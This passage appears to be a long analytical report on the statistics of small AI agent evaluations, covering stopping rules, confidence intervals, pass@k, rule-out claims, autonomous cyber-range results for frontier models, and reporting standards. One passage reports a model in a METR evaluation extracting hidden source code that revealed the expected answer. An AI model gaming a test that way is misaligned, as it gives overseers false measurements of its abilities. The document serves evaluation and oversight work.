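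A confidence interval depends on the tester's plan for when to stop, because its coverage depends on what other results the plan could have produced. If an agent passes nine tasks and then fails the tenth, the exact 95% interval has a lower limit of 55.5% when the tester had planned to run ten tasks. If the tester had planned to stop at the first failure, a result at least this good requires nine successes in a row, which has probability θ⁹ when the true success rate is θ. The lower limit then solves θ⁹ = 0.025 and is 66%. In a test of whether the true rate exceeds 60%, the p-value is 0.046 under the first plan and 0.010 under the second.

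Frequentists object that ignoring the plan for when to stop testing lets a tester mislead people. If an agent's true success rate is exactly 50%, a tester who keeps adding tasks until the 95% credible interval excludes 50% is certain to succeed eventually, given enough tasks. Bayesians reply that if true rates are distributed as the prior describes, 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate under any stopping rule. The rule can push coverage far below 95% at a particular value such as 50%, but a uniform prior gives that exact value zero probability.

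Both points are correct. The Bayesian answer seems adequate for a tester who just wants a good estimate. It is less reassuring when a developer must show that its agent exceeds a fixed threshold and can decide when to stop testing, because coverage near that threshold then matters most.

This disagreement disappears when the developer hides attempts. The data are then "nine tasks solved within an unknown number of attempts", and the probability of that result depends on the number of attempts. A frequentist can't calculate coverage for an unknown procedure, and a Bayesian needs a prior on the number of attempts. Suppose that 1, 3 and 10 attempts are equally plausible, all tasks are equally hard, and the prior on the single-attempt success rate is uniform. The posterior mean of that rate is then 56%, compared with 83% if each task were known to have had one attempt, and the probability that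 the rate is above 70% is 33% rather than 89%.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a free tool that works with its Inspect software and can end parts of an evaluation early. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, so unnecessary attempts are expensive.

The tool fits a hierarchical Bayesian model while the evaluation is running and watches the width of the credible interval, both for each task and for the whole group of tasks. It stops under either of two rules:

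1. The interval is narrower than a limit chosen in advance. In the published tests this was five percentage points, with 97% intervals.
2. The interval has nearly stopped shrinking, so further attempts would add little. This rule can end an evaluation while the interval is still wide.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten repetitions. Pilditch ran all the repetitions and recorded where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs, or 59% to 84% with pass-or-fail scoring. The pass-or-fail scores at those stopping points differed from the scores for all the repetitions by 0.6 points on average.

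Those large savings come from exam questions and writing prompts, with many more items than most agent suites have. AISI warns that leaner designs may save less. With ten tasks, ten attempts per task, a success rate of 60% and an intraclass correlation of 0.6, even the interval for the fixed suite would be about 13 points wide after all 100 attempts, so the five-point rule would never apply.

The precision also applies only to the tasks in the test. Pilditch calls the estimated quantity the population-level success probability, but the tool calculates it by averaging the success probabilities of the individual tasks. With 200 tasks, a 50% success rate and the same intraclass correlation, a 97% interval for new tasks would be at least 12 points wide, however many times each task was repeated. In simulations, nominal 94% intervals from the pass-or-fail model contained the true value only about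 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to finite samples, but ignoring the chance variation in which tasks were chosen may also contribute.

Optstop has a safeguard for rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. In a simulation where the actual rate was 0.65%, Optstop stopped after 120 attempts without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. Optstop has no matching safeguard for rare failures. That makes sense for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous at all, but a customer who needs an agent to succeed 99.9% of the time is concerned about rare failures.

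The Stopping Rule Principle requires a prior fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover optstop's decisions about individual tasks, for which the tool builds the prior partly from the results so far. Pilditch acknowledges this and argues that the prior's influence fades quickly, while decisions about whole groups use an ordinary fixed prior. The tool logs the reason for each stop, so a tester can report which rule ended the evaluation.

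### Methods that stay valid at any stopping time

Frequentist methods can also allow for early stopping, but they then require stronger evidence. If a tester checks an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, correct for this with a method from clinical trials. The tester fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each, which is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 for five checks. Using results from 206 vision-language models, they found that stopping at a margin of ±2.5 points would save 80% of the cost. The method relies on a normal approximation and their experiments started with 600 examples, so it isn't suitable for an evaluation with ten tasks.

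Anytime-valid methods let the tester stop after any result, without a preset schedule. One such method is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can stop whenever the current interval is narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) constructs confidence sequences for question benchmarks and chooses each next question using predictions based on earlier models' results.

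*CELEUS* (2026) uses a related tool, the e-process, which works like a gambler's stake. To test the claim that an agent's true success rate is at most 60%, a tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each success and by 0.25 after each failure. If the true rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever the stopping rule. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, and the tester may reject the claim as soon as it does.

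Eight successes in a row bring the stake to 25.6, which is above 20, so the tester could stop there. Nine successes and one failure leave it at 9.6, and if the failure came among the first eight tasks, the stake never reached 20. The ordinary test for ten planned tasks would reject the claim on that result, with p = 0.046. Being free to stop at any time therefore makes the claim harder to reject on a small suite. The guarantee also requires the tester to include every attempt, because leaving out failures would let the stake keep growing even if the claim were true.

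### Irregular's 20 of 22

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a real result much like the invented one. The model solved 20 of 22 "atomic challenges", which are short tasks with a single objective, and 9 of 10 longer scenarios at least once each. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI gives the number of attempts or the budget for each attempt. OpenAI's system card gives the first result only as "solved 20/22", so someone who reads only the card could mistake it for a single-attempt score.

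On its own, 20 of 22 says little about one attempt. If Irregular allowed ten attempts per challenge, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 21% to 91%, even before sampling error. But Irregular also published average success rates for the three domains that the challenges cover: 100%, 100% and 52%. Assuming that each challenge counts equally within its domain, several things follow:

- Both unsolved challenges are in the third domain, since an average of 100% leaves no room for one in the others.
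- The third domain has at least five challenges. With only four, two unsolved ones would keep the average at or below 50%.
- The average over all 22 challenges is between 56% and 89%. It is 89% if the third domain has five challenges, and 56% if it has 20 and the other domains have one each. If the three domains are about the same size, it is 83% to 85%.
- Irregular made more than one attempt per challenge. With a single attempt each and two failures, the third domain's average could be 50% or 60%, but not 52%.

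The longer scenarios are even closer to the developer's announcement. Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If Irregular made the same number of attempts at each scenario and counted them all, it made at least seven at each, because with one to six attempts at ten scenarios, no whole number of successes gives a rate that rounds to 59%. With seven attempts per scenario, the 9 of 10 result alone would have shown only that the average success rate was between 28% and 90%.

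Counts of challenges solved at least once can also rank models misleadingly. In Irregular's earlier report, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 atomic challenges, two more than Astra, but in the later report Astra's average is higher than Sol's in every domain. The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be luck (p = 0.50 by McNemar's test), or Sol may have had more attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in 30.

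Sol's averages also fell between the two reports, from 98%, 91% and 56% to 94%, 85% and 51%, and the number of longer scenarios dropped from 11 to 10. The setup may have changed, so it is safer to compare the models using only the later report.

Irregular has a reasonable argument for counting a challenge as solved after one success. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs on some challenges, at about $2 per run, so an attacker could try four or five times. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts include at least one success 83% of the time. Pass@k suits this kind of threat, but the reader needs to know k or the cost.

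Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. One model solved a challenge in 1.7% of runs, and each run cost $3.81 on average, so the cost per success was about $224. For Astra, OpenAI reports only that Irregular estimated the cost per success at about a third of Sol's.

The unreported number of attempts matters most for the two challenges that Astra never solved. If Astra failed one of them five times, its true success rate on that challenge could still be as high as 45% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). After 30 failures the limit would be 9.5%, and after 100 it would be 3%. Irregular itself wrote that when a model never solves a task, it is "essential to specify how much money was spent before stopping".

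## Decisions that rest on a few tasks

The same ten results can be plenty for one decision and far too few for another. A government deciding whether to restrict a model mostly wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous at all, while a company planning to let an agent issue refunds wants to know how often the agent will get one wrong.

### Can do it, does it reliably, can't do it

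People usually want to draw one of three conclusions from a small agent test:

- An existence claim is that the agent can do something. One valid success settles it for the environment where it happened, however many failures surround it.
- A reliability claim is that the agent succeeds at least some stated share of the time, such as 95%. It needs a lower confidence limit above that share.
- A rule-out claim is that the agent can't do something, or succeeds too rarely to matter. It needs an upper limit below some small rate, since no number of failures can prove that the rate is zero.

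Showing that an agent can complete a task at all takes the fewest attempts, but someone has to check that the success is valid. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, which shows a real ability but not the one METR wanted to measure.

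Scoring errors are also more harmful here than elsewhere. If a scorer wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred, an agent that can't do the task at all has a 95% chance of at least one apparent success in 299 attempts. The same scorer would barely change an estimated success rate of 70%.

### How many failures rule out an ability

Suppose an agent fails all n of its attempts. If its true success rate is θ, the probability of this is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

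(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact limit with the whole 5% risk on the upper side. For large n the limit is close to 3/n.

| To put the success rate below | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Attempts needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The table also works for reliability, with successes and failures swapped. An agent needs 59 successes in a row to show that its success rate is above 95%, or 93 attempts with only one failure.

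Twelve failures in a row don't rule out a success rate as high as 22% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who can try ten times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

These limits assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. They apply only to the tested environment, or to a population of environments if each attempt used a new one drawn at random. Suppose an agent fails six times on each of ten random networks. Treating all 60 failures as independent gives an upper limit below 5% for the average success rate across networks. If success rates follow a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%.

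A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to the agent with the prompts, tools and budget the tester gave it. A model can fail all 299 attempts because its instructions were poor or its token limit was too low, and the formula will still give an upper limit below 1%. That limit is correct for the agent as tested, but it may not hold for an agent run with more money or a better harness. A rule-out claim therefore needs evidence that the tester made a serious effort to get the model to perform as well as it could.

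Ruling out very small success rates takes many attempts. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failures without a success, which is rarely possible for tasks that take a day. It can be faster to test a short step that the agent can't avoid. The agent's success rate on the whole task can't be higher than its success rate on that step. But a capable agent may find a way around the step that the tester didn't think of, and then this limit doesn't hold.

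### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional company's network, is the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike AISI's earlier simulation, "The Last Ones", it has no deliberately planted way in. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves, which is an existence question.

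The answer is yes for both Astra models. The times and costs below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The intervals are exact two-sided 95% intervals for success on this one network.

| Model | Runs solved | Interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 73.5% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 71.5% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
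| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fault had nothing to do with the model. If so, leaving the run out is reasonable. Counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12 and lowers the bottom of the interval from 71.5% to 61.5%. The choice matters little, because the model has solved the network either way and neither count is enough to show that it is 95% reliable.

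A perfect score on 12 runs is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would solve all 12 in 28% of tests, and one with a rate of 80% would do so in 7%. The success rates also don't distinguish the two Astra models, although their median times and costs suggest that the newer one is more efficient. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the median time and cost $50.

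The strength of the conclusion about Sol depends on how many attempts it made. Its success rate could be as high as 22% if it made 12 attempts, or 45% if it made five. According to Thesis9, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A time limit can make a large difference. Stopping every GPT-6 Astra run after 40 hours would have turned at least half of its successes into failures, unless the model had worked faster to meet the deadline.

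A government institute could afford further runs. At the median cost of $168 each, 59 runs would cost about $10,000 and 299 about $50,000. These totals are rough because the average cost may differ from the median, and unsuccessful runs may use more of their budget.

### The conditions of the test

The test conditions probably create more uncertainty than the small number of runs. Several of them helped the models:

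- AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- An error in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they in effect started as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an attack and respond. One Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons, and the software patches dated from before September 2026.

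The lack of internet access also held the models back. Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The network's small size could have helped the models, because a smaller network is easier to navigate, or hindered them, because it has fewer ways in.

The successes are still valid, but because of the setup error, they show only that the models can take over this network from something like an existing foothold. More runs with the same error, however many, wouldn't show whether the models could do it from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

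### From one network to others

For a claim about networks in general, twelve successes on one network count as roughly one observation. If Zero Energy were a randomly chosen network, one success would give an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the share of networks the agent can break into. A uniform prior would give 16% to 99%. Both intervals are too wide to be much use for estimating how many companies are vulnerable.

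But AISI made Zero Energy hard on purpose, and an agent that can defeat strong defences can probably defeat many weaker ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the network's security design, makes roughly this inference. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the agency's view that the newest models may well be able to break into some British companies' networks, especially ones that fall short of basic security standards. The NCSC also warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

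Both statements seem right, but the inference from a hard network to easier ones depends on the networks differing mainly in how hard they are, and real networks differ in other ways. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a US government exercise in which human testers gained initial access to two organisations. A water facility quickly isolated and stopped the intrusion, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alerts, so it can't show how often a response like the water facility's would have stopped the models.

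Other results also show that success on one hard target needn't carry over to another. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra too and saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the targets were different and the budgets may have been too. But it does show that claims to have ruled out a capability are fragile. Someone who read only Irregular's report might have concluded that the model couldn't break into hardened networks, and a single success on Zero Energy would have proved them wrong.

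### When to act on an uncertain result

Neither restricting a model nor deploying it requires certainty. Let C be the cost of some precaution, L the loss it would avoid if harm were otherwise going to occur, and p the probability of that harm. Skipping the precaution costs pL on average, so it is worth taking when

p > C/L

Suppose an agent has solved 9 of 10 network-penetration tasks, with one attempt at each, and the tasks are a random sample of the networks that matter. The exact interval for its success rate is 55.5% to 99.7%.

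A government is considering limiting the agent to vetted users. The limit would cost $20 million in lost business and administration, and would prevent an attack that costs $500 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability of harm without it is above 20/500, or 4%. Officials think there is a 20% chance that, without the limit, somebody will make one serious attempt at the attack. Multiplying this by the agent's success rate gives a probability of harm of 11% at the bottom of the interval and 20% at the top, so the limit is worthwhile at every point in the interval.

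In practice, restrictions don't block every disallowed request. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a determined attacker can keep trying. But even if the restriction prevented only half of the expected loss, the threshold would be 8%, still below 11%.

A security company wants to use the same agent, unsupervised, to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks. A human tester costs $5,000 per network, and a weakness that the agent misses costs $50,000. If the human would have found that weakness and the agent costs almost nothing to run, replacing the human saves money only when the agent's failure rate is below 10%. The interval for the failure rate is 0.3% to 44.5%, which extends far above 10%, so the test doesn't justify deployment. With a uniform prior, the expected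 failure rate is 17%, so the company would save $5,000 per network but lose an average of about $8,300 to missed weaknesses.

Both decisions use the same interval and the same rule, but restriction makes sense if the success rate is above 20%, while deployment makes sense only if it is above 90%. Ten tasks are enough to tell whether the rate is above 20%, but not whether it is above 90%.

### Acting on the average or on the limit

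When an interval includes the threshold, people disagree about which number to use for the decision. Minimising expected loss means using the average probability of harm, while a cautious regulator may want the interval's upper limit to be below the threshold before relaxing its requirements.

Suppose the agent had instead failed all 12 attempts at tasks like these. The upper limit on its success rate would be 22%, just above the government's 20% threshold, so a regulator that requires evidence ruling out a rate above the threshold would still restrict it. With a uniform prior, though, the average success rate is 1/14, or 7%, and the probability of harm is 1.4%, so restricting the agent would cost more than it is expected to save.

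Allowing for retries changes the answer again. If the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one success, averaged over the same posterior, is 10/23, or 43%. The probability of harm is then 8.7%, which is above the 4% threshold. With the Jeffreys prior it is about 5%, still just above the threshold. In this example, the number of attempts an attacker can make matters more than the choice between the average and the limit.

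A good objection to always acting on the upper limit is that no finite test can bring it to zero. If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold will be lower than any test can reach, so the regulator will restrict every model whatever the results. The usual reply is that averages depend on a prior, and a prior based on last year's models may badly underestimate this year's. I find the expected-loss approach more useful for choosing among precautions, as long as the analyst tries a prior that allows for surprising progress.

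Some precautions take so little effort that they can be worthwhile even if the probability of an AI attack is small. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Its advice includes one such precaution, removing unnecessary systems from the internet.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

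OpenAI has a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
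- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

Neither criterion includes a success rate. Both are about whether the model can do something, but "many" in the exploit criterion requires successes on a range of systems, so even a thousand successes on one network wouldn't meet it. The criterion about novel attack strategies is much closer to requiring only one success, so a single valid success could be strong evidence that the model meets it.

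On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an upcoming model. Although the preliminary evaluations were only a few days old, OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including isolated testing environments and restricted network access, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. The cost-based rule supports acting this early if a pause would do much less harm than an uncontrolled Critical model could.

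In practice, OpenAI rules out a capability without requiring its probability to be zero, a standard that almost no model could meet. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, and its system card reports that Sol was unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. The strength of this rule-out claim depends on how many targets and attempts there were and how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with the claim, but they add only one target.

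OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in its system card of November 17. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks its own results support the rating, especially the criterion on novel attack strategies. I agree that they are good evidence for it. AISI saw both models do original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations, and nobody had planted a route for them to find.

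The evidence for that rating is weakest on whether a network without defenders counts as a hardened target, and whether an attack is end-to-end when a setup error has given the attacker extra access. One success on a corrected and actively defended network would help answer both questions, but increasing the number of successes from 12 to 100 in the same setup would not.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the rating, with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber help. It offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users. OpenAI was therefore choosing among several degrees of restriction, each with different drawbacks and a different effect on the expected loss.

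### An agent for customer transactions

A firm deciding whether to let an agent process refunds needs to know how often the agent fails, so showing that it can issue one refund correctly helps little. Suppose each refund the agent handles saves $4 of staff time, and each mistake costs $60 to fix. The agent saves money overall only if it fails on fewer than 4/60, or 6.7%, of refunds, which means its success rate must be above 93.3%.

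At 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 refunds, the score GPT-6.2 Astra got on Zero Energy, would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. At that rate, mistakes would cost about $13 for every $4 saved. To show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 6.7%, the agent would need 44 successes in a row, or 70 refunds with at most one failure. These should be different refunds drawn at random from the firm's own records.

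Requiring a perfect score would also reject many good agents. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has only a 41% chance of succeeding 44 times in a row. A test of 200 refunds that allows up to seven failures gives the firm the same protection, and the same agent would pass it 95% of the time. Refunds take minutes, so a firm can usually run 200 of them, but 200 runs of a day-long task would be a major project.

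Many agents would fail such a test. The best model in Li and colleagues' study of office tasks succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and a 33.5% failure rate would cost this firm about $20 per refund. The study's tasks may be harder than ordinary refunds, which is another reason for the firm to test the agent on its own cases.

The firm can also have a person approve each refund. Suppose each approval costs $1 and the reviewer catches four in five mistakes, which staff then redo for $4. The average cost of a failure drops from $60 to $15.20, and the agent is worth using at any failure rate below about 20%. After 9 successes in 10 refunds, the expected failure rate under a uniform prior is 17%, so the firm could expect to save about 50 cents per refund. It could still lose money, because the exact interval for the failure rate extends to 44.5%. But every approved or corrected refund is another result,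 and after a few hundred of them the firm would know whether it still needed the approvals.

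## What a report should state

A firm choosing an agent for refunds can test it on its own records, but most readers of a published success rate can't repeat the test and depend on what the tester wrote down. The developer that announced 9 of 10 could answer almost every question about its result on one page, mostly from its own logs.

### The minimum report

Ten items would let a reader check the number and see how far it applies:

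1. The quantity the number estimates. The developer should say whether 90% is the chance that one attempt succeeds or that at least one of several does, and whether it applies to these ten tasks or to long software jobs in general. Singh and Singh point out that a different prompt, token limit or scorer changes the quantity itself, so the rule for success belongs here too.
2. How the developer chose the tasks. This covers the pool they came from, the selection rule, and whether anyone had already run the agent on them. Readers can work around some of the other gaps with bounds, but they can't calculate their way out of this one.
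3. The number of tasks and the number of attempts, given separately. "90 of 100" could mean a hundred tasks or ten.
4. The number of successes at each task. Readers can use these counts to recalculate the success rate, its interval, pass@k and pass^k. If a rival publishes counts for the same tasks, they can also compare the two agents task by task.
5. Tokens, time and money per attempt, both the limit and the amount used. Money alone is hard to interpret, because public cost figures depend on prices, cached input and each harness's accounting, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes. Failed attempts need their own figures, since they often cost more than successes. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends giving the cost of failure and the token budget with any cost per solved task.
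6. What a retry carried over. An agent that remembers its last attempt, finds its old files or gets an error report has an easier job than one starting fresh.
7. The stopping rule. Three attempts planned in advance give different evidence from attempts that continued until one worked.
8. The runs left out, and why. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated each agent configuration on four tasks, and 42% of the combinations of configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others. A developer that silently dropped unfinished runs could change its score a lot. *ETA* (2026), a paper on robot agents, recommends recording why every attempt ended, with separate labels for task failures, exhausted resources and broken infrastructure.
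9. How the developer calculated the interval, and whether it treated tasks or attempts as the independent units. "95% confidence interval" can refer to two ranges of very different widths.
10. The exact model version, the harness and the settings. If the developer tried several prompts or harnesses first, it should say so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators, recommends logging each change to the test procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

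It also matters who ran the test. Canada's industry ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the company whose system they tested (*What information should AI evaluators share?*).

### Two benchmarks that readers can check

LatchBio, a company that makes software for analysing biological data, has published two benchmarks that supply much of this information. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 146 tasks in analysing where genes are active within a tissue, ran each task three times, and calculated intervals from the task averages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, with an interval of 31.3% to 45.4%, or about 7 points either way. Treating the 438 attempts as independent would have given an interval of less than 5 points either way.

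The intervals for small groups of tasks are suitably wide. Opus 4.5 scored 62% on normalisation, a step that makes measurements comparable, with an interval from 17% to 100%. The published percentages for that group are consistent with seven tasks attempted three times each. A reader who saw only the 62% might think normalisation was one of the model's strengths.

The same paper shows why a report should state the harness and the budget. Opus 4.5 scored 38% in a basic harness, 48% in Claude Code and 62% in LatchBio's own harness, so "Opus 4.5 scored 62%" would be misleading. LatchBio also wrote the tasks, which may have given its harness an advantage, but readers can allow for this because the paper names the company and the harness. Two Grok models reached the 100-step limit in 119 of their 876 attempts and failed all 119. Some of those attempts might have succeeded without the limit.

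Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, also from LatchBio, tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 106 tasks about gene regulation, again with three attempts at each. They published the number of successes and attempts, and how many tasks each agent solved at least once, at least twice and all three times. Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the full distribution. For three models in the same harness, called Pi, it looks like this:

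| Model | Tasks with 0 successes | 1 success | 2 successes | 3 successes | Single-attempt rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 9 | 13 | 36 | 45.0% | 36.3% to 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51 | 9 | 23 | 23 | 39.0% | 31.0% to 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 57 | 9 | 5 | 35 | 39.0% | 30.2% to 47.8% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 Max each succeeded in 124 of 318 attempts, but GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once (55 against 49), while Opus solved more tasks on every attempt (35 against 23). Someone who can check results and retry may prefer GPT-5.4, and someone who gets one attempt and needs to know in advance which jobs will work may prefer Opus.

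Readers can also recalculate the intervals from the four middle columns, which few developers make possible. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the 106 task averages is 45.1 points. Dividing by √106 gives a standard error of 4.4 points, and multiplying that by 1.98, the value for 106 tasks from Student's t distribution, gives the published margin of 8.7 points either way.

EpiBench's method isn't suitable for much smaller suites. If the developer's agent had always succeeded at nine tasks and never at the tenth, the method would give an interval of 67% to 113%.

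The published intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, because 47 of the tasks come from one set of zebrafish workflows and 25 from data on one kind of cancer. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that related tasks partly retest the same decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which has 97 data-analysis tasks with three attempts each, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of tasks built from the same case.

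EpiBench is a good example of how to report exclusions. It states that no output was missing or invalid and that every non-passing output counted as a failure, so readers don't need to wonder whether runs were dropped. Its main results table omits cost, so a buyer would have to ask about it.

### What published guidance requires

The usual starting point is *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic. It recommends reporting a standard error with every score and shows how to adjust that error when questions come in related groups. The adjustment also suits repeated attempts at a task, but the paper's confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, which works poorly for small tests.

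*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers agents as well as language models. The list of announcements on NIST's website in early December included no final version. NIST also published AI 800-3, the February paper by Keller and colleagues. In its summary of that paper, *New Report*, NIST argues that evaluators should choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose the assumptions behind it.

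STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, often called model cards or system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Many of its criteria set a minimum level of detail and a higher level for full credit.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) is mainly for people who build benchmarks. It concentrates on whether a task tests the intended skill and whether the scorer recognises success. Singh and Singh propose a much narrower standard for pass@k. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) has a short reporting standard for agents of all kinds.

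| Guidance | What testers should report | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Standard errors, adjusted for related questions, and paired differences between models | Average several answers per question to reduce noise |
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | The objective, the test settings, an interval or standard error, and claims no broader than the evidence | Choose the number per task by weighing cost against uncertainty |
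| STREAM | Number of items, scoring method, exact model version, how testers got the model to perform, and a measure of uncertainty | State the number of runs |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Known flaws, statistical significance, and scores for humans and for trivial agents | Clear leftover files and data between runs |
| Singh and Singh | Direct estimates, bounds and forecasts, kept apart | Make at least k attempts per task to estimate pass@k directly |
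| *World-Acting Systems* | Model, harness, costs, time taken, how often people intervened, and how serious the failures were | State retries and reset conditions, and report repeated trials |

The details on AI 800-2 come from two accounts of the draft. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports the recommendation on intervals and standard errors. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST suggests that testers consider publishing results for each item as well as the total, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

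The standard in *World-Acting Systems* is the most useful of these for a small agent test because it explicitly includes retries and what the tester reset between attempts. STREAM's checklist is more detailed but covers only part of what readers need to know about repeated runs. It requires a developer to give the number of runs, but not what determined that number or how many runs were dropped, so a developer could retry every failure and still meet that criterion.

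A report should also say whether each figure is a direct estimate, a bound or a forecast, the three categories Singh and Singh use. With ten attempts per task, the data give a direct estimate of pass@5 but only bounds on pass@100. A single figure for pass@100 from a fitted curve is a forecast, and the developer should publish it with the curve's assumptions and how well the curve predicted held-out results. A chart that joins all three with one smooth line doesn't show where the measurements end.

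### What system cards leave out

McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports often omit basic facts about method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate the standard, so they show what developers chose to disclose without it.

Practice can also vary within a single card. These are three of the cybersecurity results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, compared with the minimum report:

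| Result | Present | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: 99.2% | 262 tasks, four attempts each, and a separate single-attempt rate of 88.0% | A clear statement that 99.2% is pass@4, since the description also fits the best of four complete runs |
| ExploitBench: 100% | 41 tasks, five attempts each, full credit for one complete success | How often a single attempt succeeds |
| Irregular's short challenges: 20 of 22 | Number of challenges and number solved | Number of attempts, the budget for each, and the fact that one success was enough |

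OpenAI could fix most of this by adding a few words to each result. Labeling the first number "pass@4" would remove the ambiguity, as would labeling the third "at least once in k attempts", with k filled in. The card is better on exclusions, since it gives the laboratory-protocol score both with and without the adjustment for refusals.

### The 9 of 10 result, rewritten

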